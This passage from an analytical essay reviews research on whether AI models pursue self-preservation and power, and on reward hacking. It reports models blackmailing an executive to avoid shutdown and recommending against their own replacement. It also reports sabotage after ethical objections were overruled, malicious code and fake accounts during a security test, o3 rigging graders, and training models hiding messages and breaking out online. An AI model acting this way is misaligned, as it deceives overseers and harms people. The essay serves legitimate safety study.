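The second column is more informative because an agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal has little reason to resist a replacement that shares the goal. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved like such an agent, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resorted to blackmail even when the replacement shared their goal. Some models still seemed to treat survival as a means to their goal, writing that they couldn't verify the new system's priorities, while others simply asserted that "self-preservation is critical". Anthropic suspects the behavior has a mixture of causes.

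No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict over goals. The behavior therefore depends on what is at stake, but the models may still be imitating fiction, since characters in novels also tend to resort to blackmail only when they have something to lose.

Anthropic also tested models with a goal conflict but no threat to the model. The model could leak confidential military designs to a rival company that seemed to share its goal, and doing so wouldn't affect its own position. Leak rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three other models. Claude Opus 4 leaked the designs under each of eight goals, from 2% of the time when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was individual autonomy. This is fairly good evidence that models reason from whatever goal a prompt gives them, but not that they converge on survival or resources,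 since leaking the designs served only the goal they were given.

Ambiguous instructions explain less of the behavior here than in the shutdown experiments. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the model still blackmailed the executive 37% of the time. A ban on disclosing confidential information only reduced the leak rate from 96% to 75%. However, Anthropic didn't specify that the bans took priority over the goal, and adding that kind of instruction worked for DeepMind.

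Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those where it had judged the situation real and 6.5% of those where it had judged it a test. If models blackmailed people because they thought the scenario was a test, we would expect the opposite. But Anthropic couldn't control what the model concluded, and the model may have been more likely to judge the situation real in runs that were already heading toward blackmail.

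All of these rates come from a search for bad behavior. Anthropic revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved often, left the models few other options, and placed the compromising emails where they were hard to ignore. A reader would also guess that the affair was included for a reason. The rates show what models can do under these conditions, and Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use when it published them.

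### Patterns learned from people

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) defend the imitation explanation in detail in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that a language model learns the whole range of ways in which people deal with each other, including threats. They see blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining in which one side has nearly all the leverage, related to unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. On their account, models normally cooperate because most writing shows people cooperating, but when a prompt combines a threat, a secret and a deadline, the model does what people in that position have often done.

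Sornette and colleagues offer an argument but no experiment, and means-end reasoning would also produce most of what they predict, such as good behavior when nothing is at stake. They even describe models as choosing, from the strategies they have learned, actions that work.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It investigates why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people and concludes that later training mostly hadn't rewarded such behavior by accident. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, so when a model was managing email with real tools, it fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do, and much of that came from science fiction.

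If this is right, changing the stories a model is trained on should change its behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another test, where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what the AI stands to gain, so means-end reasoning alone doesn't predict the difference.

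Models have also acted to save other models from shutdown in University of California experiments described by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the human instinct to protect others. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, an overview of such findings, reports that the behavior often appears without any explicit incentive. Saving another system doesn't help with most tasks, so imitation explains the behavior more easily than instrumental convergence does.

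The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, though. Thorstad argued that whether an agent goes to harmful lengths depends on how much else it cares about. Stories about admirable AIs may have given the model more to care about without affecting its ability to recognize that blackmail would work. Kutasov's experiments are strong evidence that the training text affects a model's willingness to do harm, but they don't show that the model isn't planning.

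### A bias toward staying in place

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models by asking for advice on routine software upgrades. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a new AI system scored slightly better than the old one on standard tests. The researchers asked each model whether to switch, first telling it that it was the old system and then, with the same scores, that it was the new one. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system in the first case and installing the new one in the second.

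The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that doesn't reason before answering, and it was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. In the role of the old system, models brought up risks and switching costs that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed them in the role of the new system. Models with neither role often kept the old system if the scores were close and chose the new one otherwise. The most biased models departed from this neutral judgment mainly when they answered as the old system.

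The result is impressively consistent, but it is doubtful evidence for instrumental convergence. The models were comparing scores, and replacement wouldn't have interrupted any task. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot, whereas we might expect more reasoning to strengthen a bias that came from planning ahead. A tendency to produce arguments for whatever role the model has would lead to the same pattern.

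Models' suspicion that they are being tested also complicates this. Adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" reduced the rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 33.2% to 19.7% but didn't reduce it for the non-reasoning version. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from guessing what the testers want. A low rate is also not always a good sign. In a follow-up with real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced even by systems that had scored worse.

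Migliarini and colleagues also found less bias when they described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one. An agent that cares about its goals should worry less about a successor likely to share them, but an agent loyal to its own kind would also show less bias in this case.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so it seems to be the training stage where instrumental goals are most likely to appear through means-end reasoning. If models only imitated the stories in their training data, this stage should have little effect, because it doesn't add any stories.

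In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such goals. It has 76 prompts in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behavior.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports results on this test for 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published snapshots from its training. The share of instrumental answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers, rose to 46.1% near step 200 of reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its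 first and last versions.

The early rise is less clear than it looks. Most of it came before reinforcement learning, when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the rate to 38.2%. The snapshots on either side of the peak were at 34.2% and 38.2%, and a single answer changes the rate by 1.3 points. The two judge models that scored the answers gave the same verdict 69% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time at the peak, where agreement was lowest.

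The fall is better supported. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing an instrumental answer and 3 started producing one. If prompts were equally likely to change in either direction, a split that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The judges also agreed on 88% of the final answers.

The fall still has several possible explanations. The researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run out of space before proposing anything. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to math and coding problems gives a model no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. They also warn that the model may still be capable of such reasoning but have become less likely to express it.

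The prompts can also encourage scheming. One asks an AI organizing a climate conference how it would handle skeptics, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that answers with a secret plan may only be following the request. The harmful tone of some prompts explained little of the variation in scores, but every version of the model received the same hints. The test is therefore better at measuring changes between versions than at measuring how often a model would scheme without encouragement.

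The results are evidence against the simple prediction that any reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are much weaker evidence about training on long real-world tasks, where staying switched on and having resources would often help.

### The models of 2026

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the test in which earlier models blackmailed a fictional executive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored zero partly because developers trained them on similar scenarios. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than later Claude models, which didn't have this training. A zero on a well-known test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

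Some models still fail in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, with 20 runs each. Managers had overruled each model's ethical objections to the experiment it was running. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs and interfered openly in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did so.

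But open interference was common. Among the Claude models, it ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Opus 4.7 to 13 for Opus 4.6, with 5 for the newer Opus 4.8. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce this behavior, mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the differences between models may partly reflect the search. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no cases.

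Gemini sabotaged the experiment because it objected to it, even though this went against its assigned task. In one run it reasoned that canceling the experiment openly would fail because the staff would restart it. This is the kind of strategic deception the classic arguments describe, in pursuit of a goal that didn't come from the operator. Suspecting a test doesn't explain the behavior well. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't, too small a difference to mean much.

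The most serious case involved real people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no harm.

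Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Nobody designed this test to provoke deception, and nobody threatened the model, so it is better evidence that a model will deceive people during a task than the blackmail scenario is. But the task was hacking, so the prompt had already put the model in the role of an attacker.

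Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that the institute at first couldn't tell whether the model knew it was affecting the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

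This is some of the best evidence against treating suspicion of a test as a complete explanation. A model that attacks only because it thinks nobody involved is real should stop when it recognizes that somebody is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Suspicion of a test can also explain good behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

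Incidents this serious seem rare, at least in the records Anthropic has searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. We can't calculate a risk per task from that figure, because the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of the transcripts.

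### How much the evidence supports

The best-supported part of the claim is that language models can identify when survival or deception would help with a goal and will sometimes act accordingly. They don't have to be utility maximizers to do this. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive only when its goal was at stake, and the models in the shutdown experiments complied once their work was done.

The evidence that models pursue survival, resources and power in general is much weaker. Models stopped resisting shutdown when they had clear priorities, and few of these experiments offered them resources or lasting power. When self-protection didn't depend on a goal, as when Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to prevent its replacement by an equivalent model, imitation explains the behavior at least as well as planning does.

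Newer models misbehave less, but this doesn't refute the claim, because their developers trained them against misbehavior, an exception Omohundro allowed for. A fairer test would compare versions of one model that had the same safety training but different amounts of training on long tasks. Researchers would vary whether a shutdown interrupts the task, make it equally clear each time which instructions take priority, and use situations that don't resemble a familiar story. If better planners resisted only the shutdowns that interrupted their work, and did so across many kinds of task, imitation would be a poor explanation. If the extra training made no difference, that would cast serious doubt on the claim for systems built this way.

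## What optimization does to a badly specified goal

In Wiener's bottle factory, Yudkowsky's smiley faces and Bostrom's paperclips, a machine produces roughly what people asked for but nothing like what they wanted. The classic arguments mix two explanations. One is that the machine follows its instructions literally because it doesn't understand what people meant. The other is that strong selection for a high score on an imperfect measure favors whatever scores well for the wrong reasons, even if everyone involved understands the real goal. Language models have made misunderstanding much less likely, but selection still has this effect.

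### The literal genie

In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and generated millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumor, because testing the compounds on everyone is the fastest way to find one that works.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the term "literal genie" for the failure in which an AI follows a specification literally instead of using common sense. Such failures were a regular topic of discussion in the 2010s, and there were real examples, such as a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Byrnes complains that many people now treat the worry as almost a joke, but he expects it to return with more brain-like AI.

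Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer is to save lives and prevent suffering. Thorstad thinks a literal reading is likely only if engineers have to turn a goal into a simple formula, such as the time people spend watching videos. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can interpret an instruction the way a person would.

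This was a single conversation with a leading question, and GPT-4o had no laboratory to work in. But everyday use supports the same conclusion. People constantly give language models vague instructions, and someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Chicago doesn't expect one with a two-day layover. If the models usually interpreted requests the way Russell's machine does, few people would pay for them.

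People specify goals in prompts, but developers also specify them when they decide what to reward in training. A model's common sense doesn't automatically correct a mistake in the reward, because training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective and rise in the rankings, even though the people who ran them presumably knew what a good student was.

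The mildest form of the law requires only noise. Suppose a company gives its job applicants a test, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus luck:

proxy = true value + error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show what to expect if the two parts are independent and both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve:

expected true value = average true value + proxy lead × Var(true value) ÷ [Var(true value) + Var(error)]

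The proxy lead is how far a score is above the average score, and Var is variance, a measure of spread. If ability and luck have the same variance, the fraction is one half, so an applicant who scores 40 points above average has an expected advantage of only 20 points in ability, and the other 20 points are luck. If luck has three times the variance of ability, the expected advantage in ability is 10 points.

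With this kind of noise, selection gives disappointing results but does no harm. In the equal case, each extra point of score brings half a point of ability, so the company should hire the top scorer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome is very different when huge errors are less rare. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as they are for personal wealth. Suppose true value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is either normal with the same standard deviation or heavy-tailed, exceeding x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1). One in 100 of the heavy-tailed errors is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100.

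| Proxy score is at least | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When the error is normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a mixture of quality and luck, because a huge amount of either would be extremely rare. When the error is heavy-tailed, luck alone is by far the most likely explanation, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. In that case, mild selection for high scores raises expected quality, but increasingly strict selection brings it back toward 0, the same as picking at random.

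Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic" because selection ends up achieving nothing, not because it does damage. Selection does worse than random choice only if whatever raises the error also tends to lower the true value. For instance, a student who practices test tricks has less time to learn the subject.

Developers often try to limit the effect of reward errors by penalizing a model for drifting from its original version. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the model gives every answer with the same probability as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives a particular answer one time in a million, and a faulty reward assigns that answer a million points. A model that gives it one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, scores about 1,000 points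 more on average. Its KL divergence is less than 0.01, whereas picking the best of ten of the original model's answers gives a divergence of 1.4.

The reward models that developers use may not have such bad errors. Kwa and colleagues tested a few by scoring thousands of texts and by searching for text that would get an extremely high score. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. But their reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, and the researchers warn that this is probably false for real rewards.

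They also point out that a reward with an upper limit prevents this kind of catastrophe. A pass-or-fail test of a program has such a limit, because no error can earn more than a pass. But a fake solution that passes earns as much as a real one, so training may favor whichever is easier to find.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as optimization continues. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on its comparisons between pairs of answers, then optimized a language model for a high proxy score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score.

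With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The original model has a true reward of 0. The number α reflects how much optimization raises the true reward at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward curve bends downward later. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

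Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The true reward then peaks at d = α ÷ 2β = 2, or choosing among about 150 answers. It falls back to 0 at d = 4, or about 24 million answers, and beyond that the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 when d is about 2.7 times that value.

The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which may be true of ordinary answers but not of very long ones.

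Larger proxies and more training data made the problem milder. Penalizing drift had about the same effect as stopping early. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more, since the true reward peaked at nearly the same distance with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues also calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new proxy based on fresh judgments, would add βd log k to the final true reward if α and β stayed the same.

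The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the quality of the answers.

Using a model in place of people also leaves out people's mistakes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and the formulas may fail for models that can.

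### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimizing a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true goal rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders. Otherwise, a higher score on the proxy can never mean a worse result on the true goal.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but safe, because the robot can earn more only by cleaning at least one more rewarded room, and in exchange it can neglect at most the kitchen. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms.

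A proxy reward that ignores how much each room matters can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together but the proxy gives a higher reward for those two.

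Even the safe proxies become unsafe if the robot can behave randomly. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten earns only 0.9 on average but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If we allow every random mixture of actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behavior exactly as the true goal does and useless ones that give everything the same score. The problem remains even if we consider only behavior that is nearly optimal by the proxy. If the list of possible behaviors is finite, however, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. That paper also proves a similar result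 for an agent that has the right goal but plans with an inaccurate model of the world. For almost any inaccuracy, some plan looks better than an alternative in the model but turns out worse in reality.

Under these theorems, a proxy counts as hackable even if the behaviors it ranks wrongly differ only slightly, or if training would never discover them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it doesn't matter that its reward would undervalue doing so. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their result rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly every real reward, but only experiments can show how much harm the errors do.

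### From circling boats to checkable answers

The early examples of reward hacking come from systems that learned games and simple physical tasks by trial and error. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting bonus items. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down.

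Misunderstanding and selection are hard to tell apart in these cases. The boat agent exploited its score, but it also had no concept of a race, so it had no way to predict that anyone would object.

Reward hacking also occurs without reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that learned to identify pneumonia from labeled chest scans. It learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

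Learned reward models added another source of error. To give ChatGPT more personality, OpenAI trained a reward model to favor a "Nerdy" style. This model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbot learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models, which also mentioned goblins excessively. Training amplified an error in the reward, and this could happen without anyone misreading an instruction.

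Such errors also occur with rewards based on checkable outcomes, which were expected to leave less room for them because they don't depend on anyone's taste. Passing a test is still a proxy for solving the problem, and reasoning models have found many ways to pass without solving it.

### Cheating that the model recognizes

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 behaved in tests by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do without human help. In one test, o3 had to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism for timing it properly. In another test, o3 redefined what it means for two results to be equal, so that any answer counted as correct.

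METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, though the tasks there were also harder.

After o3 produced the plan to steal the answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so some of the behavior could still come from misunderstanding.

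METR also added various instructions to one of the RE-Bench tasks and ran each version 20 times. Rogero gives the share of runs in which o3 planned to cheat:

| What METR added to the task | Planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

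A 10-point difference is only two runs, so the instructions may have had no effect. An agent that cheated because it didn't know what the designers wanted should have stopped when they told it.

METR says o3 may have treated the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The Alzheimer's story was somewhat contrived, and the model may not have believed it. But the human experts who tried METR's tasks had a financial reason to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

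The model received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR therefore treats the cheating as a habit that the model learned when similar behavior earned reward in training. This agrees with Turner's point that a network can keep a behavior after engineers delete the reward program. Further evidence comes from a study, summarized by Rogero, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to believe certain things about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then examined what it did when these preferences conflicted. The model strongly favored the grader, and this tendency grew as its reinforcement learning progressed.

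Other experiments suggest that models find exploits by searching for a better score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on a series of text games with a built-in way to cheat. Three models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the cheat, and once they had cheated, they almost always did so again. A model that misread the rules would be more likely to cheat from the start. Two other models never cheated in this setup. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that some leading coding models detect that they are in a test environment and exploit it anyway.

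These results weaken Thorstad's argument but don't refute it. GPT-4o could explain what was wrong with giving people tumors, but o3 could also explain what was wrong with its own plan, so a correct answer in conversation is poor evidence of how a model will act when a score is at stake. Thorstad's argument is stronger on severity, because faking the speed of a program is much less serious than Russell's medical experiment. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, since o3 described its methods openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

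### When cheating spreads

More seriously, a model that learns to cheat on tests may start to behave badly in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks that a model could exploit, then checked for misaligned behavior elsewhere. By the end, the runs that discovered the exploit were using it almost 100% of the time.

One known remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. This is meant to let the model learn to cheat without also learning to defy people. The researchers tried to build this permission into the model's beliefs by first training it on synthetic documents saying that exploiting the task was acceptable. But in nearly every run, the model began to cheat within 10 to 15 training steps, and the misaligned behavior spread more than it did without the documents.

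Neither the literal genie nor Goodhart's law would lead us to expect this spread. Goodhart's law implies that a model trained on a faulty test will get better at passing the test than at the real task, but not that it will become less trustworthy elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that pretraining taught the model what kind of person cheats, and that rewarding the cheating strengthened that character's other traits. If so, imitative pretraining protects against literal readings of a goal but also creates a new way for a small error in a reward to have wide effects.

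### Better tests and better training

By 2026, models could cheat in more elaborate ways. According to Rogero, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one test. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix instead of working one out. This makes the score a bad measure of ability, though it isn't necessarily cheating in ordinary work, where programmers often look up solutions.

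The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark showed the same trend except for Claude models, and a third showed the opposite trend. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of cheating were discovered only after the fact, in leading models that are impractical to study under controlled conditions. The trend may therefore depend on which tests researchers happened to examine.

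Developers have clearly made some progress. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that were impossible to complete honestly:

| Task and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
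| Using a computer, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than the older model in every case. An instruction not to cheat also made a large difference, unlike in METR's tests of o3. OpenAI reports a similar improvement for GPT-6 Astra after changing its pretraining data and how it graded answers in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

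Rates of cheating now differ widely between developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests in which the AI safety company Gray Swan ran each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This strongly suggests that training on checkable outcomes doesn't have to produce a high rate of cheating.

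Low rates of cheating still need careful checking. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. In an OpenAI experiment that METR cites, the monitor's verdict became another proxy, and models under this kind of pressure kept cheating in ways that were harder to detect. METR thinks it would be more robust to use the monitor to find weaknesses in a test and then fix the test, because this removes the opportunity to cheat without teaching the model to hide its cheating.

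### Where the two claims now stand

The literal-genie claim depended on a machine that receives its goal without the background knowledge people use to interpret one another. Language models have that knowledge, so the conclusion no longer follows, and they don't usually interpret everyday requests monstrously. The claim is falsifiable, so Thorstad's small experiment could count against it. It may still be right about systems that learn only from a reward written in code. Whether models that understand human values also share them is a separate question.

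Goodhart's law doesn't depend on any of the assumptions that language models have overturned. It requires an imperfect measure and strong selection, but not a utility function or even a system with goals. In best-of-n sampling, researchers generate several answers from an unchanged language model and keep the one with the highest score, yet the true reward still falls if they choose among too many answers. The same problem has appeared in game-playing agents, medical image classifiers, chatbots and reasoning models, which learn in very different ways.

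Goodhart's law can yield definite predictions, as Gao and colleagues showed, but people can also apply its name to almost any failure after the fact. Even METR found it hard to decide what to count as reward hacking. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR counted these attempts because they looked like a habit from training.

To test the claim, researchers should name the proxy and the true goal in advance and measure them separately. For example, they could train a coding model for longer and longer against a fixed set of tests, while experienced programmers rate its work without knowing the test results. Goodhart's law implies that the test results will increasingly overstate the quality of the work. The law would be wrong about such systems if the test results and the programmers' ratings kept rising together however long the training lasted.

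Wiener, Yudkowsky and Russell feared disaster, which is far worse than an exaggerated score. The mathematics alone doesn't show that disaster will follow, because ordinary noise only reduces the benefit of selection, and heavy-tailed errors can cancel it. A disaster also requires that whatever raises the score does great harm, and that nobody corrects the proxy in time, as Wiener recognized. Developers do correct proxies by collecting fresh judgments and repairing tests, but they have to notice the problem first.

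A recent case at OpenAI shows how long that can take. Rogero describes how, for more than two months in 2026, models in training there exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI didn't know until a system crashed in early July. The company then revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterward they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

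## Whether an AI that understands human values will share them

OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could explain that its plan was cheating, so a language model can know what people want without acting on it. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary almost independently, so a mind of any ability could understand what people want and still not act on it.

People draw two conclusions from the thesis. The modest one is that a highly intelligent AI could have terrible goals. The alarming one is that it probably will, unless someone first solves a very hard problem. This second conclusion depends much more on how engineers build AI.

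### Could a superintelligence have bad goals?

Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, his colleague Stuart Armstrong defended the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines.

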